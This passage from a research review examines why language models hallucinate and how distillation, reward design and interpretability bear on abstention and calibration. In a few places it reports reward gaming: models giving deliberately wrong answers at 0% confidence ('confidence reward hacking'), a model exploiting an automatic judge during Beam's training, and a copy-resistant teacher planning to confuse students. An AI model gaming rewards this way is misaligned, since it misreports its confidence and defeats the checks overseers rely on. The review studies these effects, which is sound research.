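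The study also compares three models given extra training in medicine or law with general models of the same size. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, another medical model, hallucinated more often than its general counterpart (76% compared with 67%), as did SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (90% compared with 64%). The specialized models presumably know more about their fields, yet only one of the three hallucinated less. Their extra training may also have changed how readily they answer.

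Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common things, to see whether invented names can stand in for real but obscure ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention on invented things correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare things, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common things. So a model that makes up details about the invented holiday "Octave of Florian" is also likely to answer questions about obscure real holidays, although some of those answers may be right.

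In a hand-checked sample of 64 abstentions, 11 included false claims about something related. A benchmark that counts every abstention as a success will miss these errors.

### Recognizing a subject and getting its details right

*KGHaluBench*, the test that asks models to describe entities, distinguishes between failing to recognize the subject and getting its details wrong. It first checks whether a response matches a description of the right person, place or work. If it does, the benchmark checks three specific facts, such as an actor's birthplace, occupation and children.

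Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted answers did not match the subject, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. The share of checked facts that were wrong fell much less, from about 52% to about 27%. Nearly 40% of the larger models' responses contained exactly one wrong fact, which is probably harder to notice than a description of the wrong person.

This contrast partly reflects how the test works. The benchmark checks details only when a model recognizes the subject, and small models probably recognize mainly famous ones. Large models also face harder questions about the details of obscure subjects. If small and large models had answered questions about the same subjects, errors of detail might have fallen further with size. Both measures also leave out abstentions, so they tend to fall as knowledge grows, as the error rate among attempts does.

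The comparison also mixes models from different developers. The full results allow a better comparison, between smaller and larger models in the same family. This table covers only the first step, recognizing the subject. All its figures are calculated except the abstentions and the error rate among attempts.

| Model | Matched | Hallucinated | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
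|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 30% | 31% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 7% | 38% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 50% | 14% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72% | 20% | 8% | 21% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 22% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 14% | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 4% | 50% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 8% | 42% |

In each of the three open families, the larger model recognized far more subjects, and its error rate among attempts was less than half the smaller model's. The error rate among misses, which is how often a model described something else when it failed to recognize the subject, hardly changed with size for gpt-oss and fell only modestly for Qwen. The larger models in those two families therefore hallucinated less mainly because they knew more.

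Llama is the exception. The 405B model matched 16 more subjects per hundred than the 8B model, yet it abstained slightly more often and hallucinated less than a quarter as often. More caution alone would have reduced the number of matches, so the larger model must at least know more. It may also be better at recognizing what it doesn't know, but more knowledge combined with more caution would produce the same figures, and Meta may have post-trained the two models differently.

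GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini show the opposite pattern. GPT-5 recognized many more subjects, but when it failed, it was about six times as likely as GPT-5 mini to give a wrong description instead of abstaining. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for the same generation show a similar gap. Because the gap appears in two such different tests, it is more likely to come from OpenAI's post-training or from the kind of subject each model misses.

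gpt-oss-20b hallucinated at very different rates on SimpleQA and KGHaluBench. On SimpleQA, it gave wrong answers to about 98% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and abstained on the rest. On KGHaluBench, it hallucinated on 28% of the subjects it didn't match and abstained on the rest, even though the prompt requested a 200-word description and didn't mention abstaining. The automatic check for matching subjects agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, but that can't account for a 70-point difference. A small model that answers nearly every short question may still decline to describe an unfamiliar person, so a size comparison on one kind of question may not hold for another.

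## What distilled models inherit from their teachers

Some small models answer questions almost as readily as large ones, possibly because of distillation. A small student model that learns its larger teacher's tendency to answer, but not all of its facts, will guess a lot. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Answers and probabilities

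In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher responds to many prompts, and the student trains on the responses as it would on any other text. The developer needs only the text, so the teacher can be another company's model.

Another kind uses the probabilities behind the text. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Suppose a teacher is completing a sentence about a botanist's birth and gives 1874 a probability of 60%, 1875 30% and 1873 10%, with each year counting as one token. If q stands for the student's probabilities, the student trains to minimize

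loss = −(0.6 log q(1874) + 0.3 log q(1875) + 0.1 log q(1873))

The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its best guess. If the developer keeps only the teacher's top choice, 1874, the loss becomes −log q(1874). This is lowest when the student gives 1874 a probability of 100%, so the student no longer learns the teacher's uncertainty.

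Sampled answers fall in between. A single answer contains only one of the three years, but if the teacher answers the same question many times, the years will appear in roughly the right proportions, and the student can learn the teacher's uncertainty from them.

### The plain manner without the fact

Suppose the teacher knows a minor botanist's birth year and writes "She was born in 1874." The student trains on this sentence and on thousands like it about other minor botanists. It has far fewer parameters than the teacher and can't store every year, but it easily learns to state a year plainly. When someone asks about a botanist whose birth year the student didn't retain, it writes the same kind of sentence with a plausible year.

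A cautious teacher doesn't prevent this. A teacher might answer 60 of 100 questions, all correctly, and decline the other 40. If its student can retain only 20 of those 60 facts but learns exactly which questions its teacher declined, it will attempt the same 60 questions and get about 40 wrong. Its error rate among misses will be about 50% (40 wrong answers and 40 abstentions), compared with zero for its teacher. The student makes these errors because it learned to abstain based on what its teacher knows, which is much more than it knows itself.

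Training on the teacher's full probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If the student can't remember which year belongs to which botanist, it minimizes its loss by spreading probability over all the years that occur in such sentences. Those probabilities reflect its uncertainty about the year, but by then it has already written "She was born in", because the teacher gave those words a high probability and "I don't know" a low one. A student can therefore be well calibrated on each token and still almost never abstain.

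In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them by the probability it assigns to them. The same problem remains, because a teacher that knows the answer will give "I don't know" a low score even when the student doesn't know it.

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters were impressed at first, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and little of its factual accuracy. A year later, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know. The model learned them slowly, and as it did, it became more likely to hallucinate. This second study didn't involve a teacher model, so it applies to distillation only by analogy. A large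 teacher's answers also contain many facts that are new to the student.

### What happens to the student's confidence

The clearest evidence on confidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025). *Distillation Scaling Laws* studies how to predict a distilled model's performance. The models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the paper examines calibration in students with 198 million. It compares the students' confidence in their top choice for the next token with how often that choice matched the real text.

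The teachers were very well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were also well calibrated, but those trained on only its top choice were overconfident. Increasing the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion improved calibration for the full-distribution students and worsened it for the top-choice students.

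This result is expected from the two loss functions, and the comparison is clean because only the teacher's signal differed. But many tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar or phrasing, and the study included no factual questions and gave the student models no chance to abstain. The study shows that distillation can create overconfidence, and that the form of the training signal determines whether it does.

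In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2, an old and small model, into ten copies of the even smaller DistilGPT2. When the students were trained on one sampled teacher answer per question, their answers varied less than the teacher's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match between the variation in a student's answers and the teacher's was 0.07 with one answer per question and 0.14 with five. A weighting method that accounted for both models' variability raised it to 0.15.

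Even the best of these figures is low, and direct fine-tuning without distillation also reached 0.15. In a separate experiment, 20 students learned from identical teacher outputs and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the narrowing didn't happen in every setup. Cui and Pei also report that using several answers reduces hallucination, but they base this on how similar the students' answers were to the reference answers, and a fluent answer with the wrong date could still score well.

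### Students of misleading teachers

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that students inherit overconfidence, in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They distilled Gemma-3-12B into Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B, and tested the students on mathematics, knowledge questions and open-ended instructions. They also trained some teachers to write more like a small model, which should make them easier to learn from. They trained others to write less like one while still answering correctly, so that rivals couldn't easily copy them.

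The table gives accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, while MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are much harder academic tests.

| Student | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before distillation | 68.9% | 34.4% | 17.5% |
| after ordinary on-policy distillation | 70.5% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| after learning from the easier teacher | 71.0% | 40.0% | 18.3% |
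| after learning from the copy-resistant teacher | 27.6% | 27.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B before distillation | 74.4% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| after ordinary on-policy distillation | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.7% |
| after learning from the easier teacher | 79.2% | 54.6% | 26.9% |
| after learning from the copy-resistant teacher | 26.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% |

Ordinary distillation did little harm and often helped. Performance collapsed only in the students of the copy-resistant teachers. Zhan and colleagues reviewed questions that these students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward. Many of the failures were fluent but false answers, especially on knowledge questions. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing, and that distillation passed this tendency on to the students.

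The evidence for that step is thin. They point to a large gap between how often a majority vote over 16 answers was right and how often at least one of the 16 was right. But on SuperGPQA, their results show a gap of 34 points for the failing Gemma student and 33 points for the same model before distillation, so distillation barely changed it. They also didn't report how often either model abstained or made things up. The teachers were unusual too. While solving a simple problem about selling duck eggs, one copy-resistant Qwen teacher considered adding numbers that would "confuse the model". Its students' failures may reveal little about students of a normal teacher.

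They also tested ordinary teachers, by sampling 16 answers to each question from a student and checking whether the distillation signal favored the right answers over the wrong ones. On SuperGPQA, the signal favored a wrong answer on 60% of questions when the teacher was Qwen3-8B and on 66% when it was the larger Qwen3-32B. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 37% and 32%. So a teacher can reinforce a student's false answers on difficult knowledge questions, and a larger teacher doesn't always do so less often.

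### Facts that distillation teaches poorly

If students copy manner more easily than facts, distillation should be worse at teaching facts than at teaching other things. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found this in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues ordinary text prediction on a smaller, better collection of text. The student was a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It trained on 60 billion more, either in the ordinary way or with a larger OLMo-2 model as its teacher.

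The table gives average scores calculated from the study's results. Factual recall covers three sets of closed-book questions, including SimpleQA. Reasoning covers six tests, mostly of mathematics.

| Mid-training method | Recall after mid-training | Recall after post-training | Reasoning after mid-training | Reasoning after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prediction | 30.3% | 27.5% | 26.1% | 38.5% |
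| Distillation, 7B teacher | 29.0% | 27.4% | 36.1% | 45.7% |
| Distillation, 13B teacher | 29.0% | 28.4% | 31.9% | 42.4% |

Distillation from the 7B teacher raised reasoning by ten points but left recall about one point lower than ordinary training did. The recall gap then closed or reversed during post-training, partly because the ordinarily trained model forgot more. During pretraining from scratch, moderate distillation improved both recall and reasoning. The one-point loss, which was limited to one stage, is far too small to explain gaps like the one between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

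He and colleagues trace the effect to tokens about which the teacher is uncertain. Suppose the text gives the year 1874, but the teacher gives it a probability of only 10%. Ordinary training sets the target for that token at 100%. If the developer weights the real text and the teacher equally, the target falls to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%, or 55%. If the student gives 1874 a very low probability, the push toward the correct year is then about 55% as strong. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, the researchers measured a push about half as strong as in ordinary training.

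Those are also the facts that the student still has to learn. The researchers divided the recall questions into five groups by the teacher's uncertainty. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where it was least certain. Mathematical text doesn't have this problem because the teacher is usually confident on it.

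They propose using the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it is most certain, and ordinary training on the rest. With the 7B teacher, this raised reasoning to 44.7% after mid-training, while recall stayed at 29.3%. When they replaced the teacher's probabilities on those tokens with its top choice, recall rose by 1.3 points but reasoning fell by 6.4. So the kind of signal that made students overconfident in Busbridge and colleagues' work may help slightly with memorizing facts.

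The results also complicate the botanist example, in which the teacher is confident and the student lacks the fact. In this study, the teacher was also unsure about most of the facts its student lacked. If that teacher abstained when unsure, it would give the student suitable examples of when to abstain. But a 7B teacher is only seven times the size of its student. A frontier model is probably confident about many facts that a small student could never store, so copying its confident manner would be more dangerous. The study didn't measure abstention, so it can't show how often its students guessed.

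### Passing on doubt

A teacher can also make its student more careful. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrained a teacher to spread its probability more widely on inputs it found difficult or got wrong. When the teacher's top choice was still wrong, the method moved some of that choice's probability to the correct answer before training the student. The models were versions of BERT, an older language model, and the task was to sort short texts into categories, such as the 77 kinds of request a bank might receive.

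Kim and colleagues' smaller student was 91.2% accurate on the bank requests, compared with 80.8% for a student that learned from an ordinary teacher's probabilities. Across five datasets, the averages were 92.5% and 88.2%. They also report better calibration on unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs. But these models only sort texts into categories, so they can't invent facts, and correcting the teacher's mistakes requires the right answers. The study shows that a teacher's uncertainty can help a student, but not that the student will decline questions it can't answer.

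*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) comes closest to testing abstention. It used SQuAD2.0, which pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. After distillation, a Qwen3 student had a correct abstention rate of 71.6% and a Llama student 73.0%. Both students did better than their teachers, and they beat the best competing distillation method by 1.7 points for Qwen3 and 2.5 points for Llama.

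Unanswerable questions made up about a quarter of these students' training examples for Qwen3 and half for Llama. More importantly, teacher and student could read the same passage. When the passage lacks the answer, both should abstain, so the student can safely copy its teacher's decision. With closed-book questions, the right decision depends on what each model has stored. A student that does well on SQuAD2.0 could still try to answer closed-book questions about dates that only its teacher has stored.

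### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that compares how often a teacher and its distilled student abstain on the same closed-book questions, so it is plausible but unproven that students copy a teacher's confidence without acquiring its knowledge.

Wang (2026) helps explain the gap in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, arguing that distillation research usually reports how much of the teacher's main score the student keeps and treats this as evidence that the teacher's other abilities survived. Ordinary distillation papers rarely report calibration or abstention. On a test that forces an answer, a student could match its teacher's accuracy even if, given the option, it no longer declined when it should. Wang relies on examples from earlier research rather than new measurements, so the paper shows that such losses can go unnoticed but doesn't establish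 how common they are.

A good test would compare more than the teacher's and student's abstention rates. In the 100-question example, both abstain on 40 questions, yet the student gives 40 wrong answers and the teacher none. It would use questions the teacher can answer and the student can't, and compare the student with a second model of the same size, trained on the same text without a teacher. This would show whether distillation makes guessing on those questions more common or whether small models guess anyway.

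*Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harmful requests passes to students through correct answers to science and mathematics questions alone. The researchers prepared one teacher that accepts harmful requests and another that avoids them, then kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. The training data contain no harmful requests and no refusals. Researchers could use the same design to study guessing, with one teacher that guesses freely and another that abstains when unsure. If their students then differed in how often they guessed, the habit must have passed through something other than examples of guessing.

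Even a good study would be hard to apply to commercial mini models, because developers rarely disclose in detail how they made them. Partial exceptions include Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM, which Busbridge and colleagues list as families in which developers have used distillation during pretraining. Gemma models guessed readily in KGHaluBench and PhantomBench, which fits the idea of inherited confidence. But Google also post-trained these models, and post-training alone can make a model answer nearly everything.

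## Training models to abstain without adding knowledge

Some commercial models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, guess far less than their predecessors, but their developers may have changed many things at once. Researchers can run a cleaner test by training a model to abstain, or to state its confidence honestly, while teaching it few or no new facts. If the model then gives fewer wrong answers, knowledge alone doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates.

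Training a model to abstain may only raise its threshold for answering, without improving its knowledge-awareness. A study can address this by showing a higher AUROC, or fewer errors at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Testing whether the gain carries over to new sets of questions is also useful, since the model might learn only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong in training.

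### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, developers often give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

If an abstention earns half a point, the model should guess only when p is above 50%. At 40% confidence, a guess earns 0.4 points on average, less than the 0.5 for declining. More generally, if a correct answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, guessing pays when pR + (1 − p)W is greater than A, which means

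p > (A − W) / (R − W)

The formula also covers the penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer that Kalai and colleagues propose, which sets the threshold at t. A developer can get the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive directly in an early phase of the work reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained three open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, once with points only for correct answers and once with a reward based on a stated threshold. They scored all the models with the threshold reward on two sets of factual questions, and the models trained on that reward did better in all six comparisons. But both 1.7-billion-parameter models still scored slightly below zero, so they would have done better by declining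 every question. The 14-billion-parameter model scored above zero on one of the two sets.

The formula only determines which behavior scores highest. A model can raise its score by estimating p more accurately, or by answering less often based on the estimates it already has. If a model is right 30% of the time and its estimates don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best strategy under the half-point reward is to decline every question.

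### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of setting one threshold, a developer can train the model to give an answer along with its confidence, and leave users to decide how much confidence they require. Let c be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A suitable reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

This reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence, c, and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is 2cp − c². This is highest when c equals p, where it is p². The model therefore gets the most reward by stating its true probability of being right, and it gets more when that probability is higher.

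Without the point for a correct answer, a model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average even if it accurately reports 40% confidence. It could avoid the loss by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and found that it can happen on real question sets. With the point included, the model earns 0.16 points on average for its best answer, reported at 40% confidence, and zero for the deliberately wrong one.

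### A small model trained only on mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. They had first tried putting a different threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. That version abstained more as training went on, but the threshold had little effect on its behavior, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

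All the training problems were mathematical. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model solved 39.5%, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5. But its AUROC was 0.90 and GPT-5's was 0.71, so the small model was much better at telling which of its own solutions were right. It had been trained to do this in mathematics, while GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence.

Factual questions are a harder test of whether the skill generalizes. Wu and colleagues ran the models on SimpleQA and required them to answer every question with a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

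| Model | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 29.9% | 0.318 | 0.748 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.377 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |

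The small model's accuracy hardly changed, but its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, higher than for either of the two most accurate models in the table. Raising the threshold can't increase AUROC, so training on mathematics seems to have improved this model's knowledge-awareness on factual questions without adding facts.

The fall in calibration error is less impressive. Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's error as on par with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, though Grok 4's is a third lower. Gemini's error is similar to the trained model's, but their confidence and accuracy differ greatly. If both models were overconfident throughout, Gemini averaged close to 100% confidence and about 55% of its answers were right, while the small trained model averaged around 52% confidence and about 6% of its answers were right.

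Wu and colleagues also report how often each model would make the right choice between answering and declining if it answered only when its confidence was at least 50%. The small model would make the right choice on 14% of the questions before training and 54% after. These figures and its accuracy imply that it would have given wrong answers to at least 80% of all questions before training and to between 40% and 46% after. That is a large reduction in its overall error rate, but nearly nine in ten of its remaining answers would still be wrong, and declining every question would have been the right choice 94% of the time.

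They conclude that calibration is "a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge". The results support the claim that it is learnable, at least for this model. But "independent" is too strong, because a model with 6% accuracy has very few correct answers to pick out, however well it ranks them.

### The same reward on other models

A second study casts doubt on how well the skill transfers. In *RL-ARC* (2026), Lee and Lee trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics, then tested them on SimpleQA and two easier sets of factual questions, NQ-Open and TriviaQA. One of their comparison methods, RLCR, uses the same reward formula as Wu and colleagues' model. The table shows RLCR's effect, with averages across the three factual sets calculated from the study's results. The Llama model was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

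| Model | AUROC on mathematics, before → after | AUROC on facts, before → after | Calibration error on facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.30 |
| Llama-8B | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.35 |

Calibration error on factual questions fell for every model, but AUROC barely changed. Training did make Qwen3-8B and Llama-8B much better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones in mathematics, but this improvement didn't carry over to facts. On factual questions, the models mostly learned to state lower confidence, which would make them abstain more at a fixed threshold, as the objection predicts.

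A control experiment supports this reading. Lee and Lee took the confidence scores from Qwen2.5-7B, trained with their method, and shuffled them at random among the questions, which removed any link between a score and its answer. Averaged over the three factual sets and three reasoning sets, the calibration error was 0.50 after ordinary training, 0.16 with their method, and 0.19 with their method's scores shuffled. Lee and Lee point out that the unshuffled scores did better, so lower or more varied confidence can't explain the whole gain, but by this measure it explains about nine-tenths.

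Their method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, did slightly better than RLCR on Qwen3-8B, raising the average AUROC on facts from 0.70 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, it made Qwen2.5-7B less confident and cut its calibration error from 0.81 to 0.43, but the model's confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.50 to 0.45.

It isn't clear why Qwen3-4B gained so much more on SimpleQA. The two studies used different models, training problems and reinforcement learning algorithms, and any of these could matter. One model clearly improved and three barely did, so it is too early to call confidence a general skill that a model can learn from mathematics and apply to facts.

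### Beam

Reflection, an AI company, trained abstention on factual questions directly in Beam, its first open-weight model. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The abstention training made up only about 3% of the tasks in one of Beam's reinforcement learning runs, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company generated short questions from documents in Beam's own pretraining data, such as which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler).

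At first the model rarely abstained, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Reflection therefore began by training it on examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third correct answers. These came from an earlier version of Beam, which had responded to each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The abstentions came from questions that version had only abstained on or got wrong, and the correct answers from questions it had only got right or abstained on. The examples therefore matched fairly closely which questions Beam could answer, unlike those a small model would copy from a much larger one. Microsoft had used a similar idea in 2024 for Phi-4, an early small model whose training included examples of declining questions it was likely to get wrong.

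In the next stage, a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the model was more than 50% confident. An earlier reward had five levels, with separate scores for confident and hedged answers. Reflection dropped it because the model learned to exploit the automatic judge, which inferred confidence from an answer's wording. The final scheme counted hedged answers as abstentions.

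Reflection found that confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. The company's explanation is that the training changes when the model answers without changing what it knows, so the model gives fewer wrong answers but no more right ones.

This is good evidence that a large model can abstain selectively, since random abstention would also have made it withhold answers it knew. But the test for known questions used only 117 held-out questions. These were grouped by how often the model had answered them correctly in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, so a loss of a few points in one group would be hard to detect.

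The reward itself also leads the model to give up some correct answers. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right on each of ten questions. Declining all ten removes about six wrong answers, but also about four correct ones. The lost correct answers would be on questions the model half knew, so accuracy on well-known questions could stay stable while total accuracy fell.

For the same reason, Beam doesn't show whether training did more than raise the threshold. The questions that the model used to answer correctly nearly every time are probably the ones it is most confident about. A higher threshold would keep those answers and remove mainly errors, which is what Reflection found. Comparing AUROC before and after training would distinguish between the two explanations, but the company doesn't report it.

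Reflection found that training made the model less likely to switch from abstaining to answering wrongly when it reasoned for longer. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Afterward, the figure was 12%. The two percentages may cover different numbers of questions, though. If the model abstained on 20 questions before training and 60 after, the number of wrong answers would barely change, from about eight to about seven. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning can make models abstain less, so it is still useful to test whether abstention persists at higher effort.

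The finished model scored 10.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, measured on the public questions from version 1. Reflection warns that a single index can hide the balance between errors and abstentions, but its final results table gives only the index for this benchmark, so it doesn't show how often the finished model guesses.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues offer the best answer to the threshold objection, because part of their main study leaves the model's answers unchanged. They compared two ways of making Qwen3-14B abstain. One was to retrain it with reinforcement learning to choose between answering and abstaining. They trained four versions this way, varying how they grouped responses for comparison, assigned thresholds to questions and set the penalty for an error.

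The other way was to leave the model frozen, have it answer every question, and use a separate score to decide which answers to show. The simpler score came from asking the frozen model whether its own answer was true and adjusting the resulting probability using 500 other questions. The other score came from a learned selector, which used a small set of added parameters trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

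The table shows results per hundred TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The first three columns are calculated from the study's coverage and error rates. The retrained model shown scored best of the four.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | 42.9% |
| Retrained model | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 22.1% |
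| Frozen model with simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 23.0% |
| Frozen model with learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 14.5% |

The original model still got 43% of its answers wrong when told to answer only above 65% or 85% confidence. Retraining removed more than four-fifths of those errors but also more than half of the correct answers. This was still more selective than cutting the original model's answers to the same number at random, which would have kept about 16 correct ones instead of 21.5.

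But the simple filter could do as well without retraining. At the 65% threshold, it showed answers to 40% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The retrained model answered about 28% of the questions, with almost the same error rate. Its results therefore give no sign that retraining made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Terven and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the retrained models, so coverage is the best available evidence.

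The retraining may have been too limited. Each run used 504 questions and, unlike Beam's training, had no preliminary examples of abstention. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If none of the responses abstains, changing the penalty threshold changes every score by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same and the model gets no signal about when to abstain. Perhaps as a result, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the best model's coverage by only two points. Coverage changed by about as much in a version trained with a fixed penalty, so the model had learned to be cautious but not to adjust its caution to the threshold.

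The learned selector improved awareness. It judged the same answers as the simple filter, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the filter. At the 65% threshold, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but 16% of the selector's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the simple filter's. A different threshold can't explain fewer errors at the same coverage. Terven and colleagues also used the selector's 8,000 labeled answers to readjust the simple filter's score, but this gave no improvement, so the selector must have learned something that the original score didn't contain.

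The selector may have learned partly which questions are hard for any model, as in the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. It is also a separate component that checks each answer after the model has written it, so the study shows that a system can get better at identifying which of its model's answers are correct, but not that the model itself will abstain better in conversation.

The improvement partly carried over to NQ-Open, which neither filter had been trained or adjusted on. The selector's AUROC there was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the simple filter. But its probabilities were too high. At the 65% threshold, only about 54% of the answers it showed were right, and its average score over the two thresholds was slightly lower than if it had shown no answers.

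Grading errors could explain some of that shortfall. The study counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer, ignoring minor differences in form, and a partial human review found that this rule had rejected some valid answers. After the review's corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly negative, but too close to zero to tell whether it was worse than always abstaining.

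On new factual questions, the selector still ranked answers well but set its probabilities too high. Lee and Lee's mathematics-trained models brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but they didn't rank their answers much better. The selector's fault is easier to repair, because a few hundred graded questions of the new kind would be enough to readjust its probabilities, whereas readjusting probabilities wouldn't improve a poor ranking.

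## Why a model answers when it does not know

Terven and colleagues trained a selector to pick out a frozen model's correct answers, and it did so better than the model's own judgment. A model may therefore contain information about what it knows that doesn't affect whether it answers. Several research groups have looked for that information inside models. Others have worked out mathematically how well any model with limited memory could separate true statements from false ones.

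### Familiar names

A model processes a question as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in them, called features, that correspond to particular concepts, and can strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the answer changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the subject of a question, such as a film or a basketball player, is familiar. Strengthening the "unknown" features could make a chat model decline questions about famous subjects, while strengthening the "known" ones could make it invent facts about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found these features by studying the base model, so a model apparently learns the distinction in pretraining and learns in post-training to use it when deciding whether to answer.

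*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the researchers' account, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar subjects suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates the familiar-subject features, so the model can answer that he plays basketball. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but it made up an answer when the researchers artificially activated the familiar-subject features.

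The mechanism can also fail with real people. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. The researchers suggest that the model recognized his name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title.

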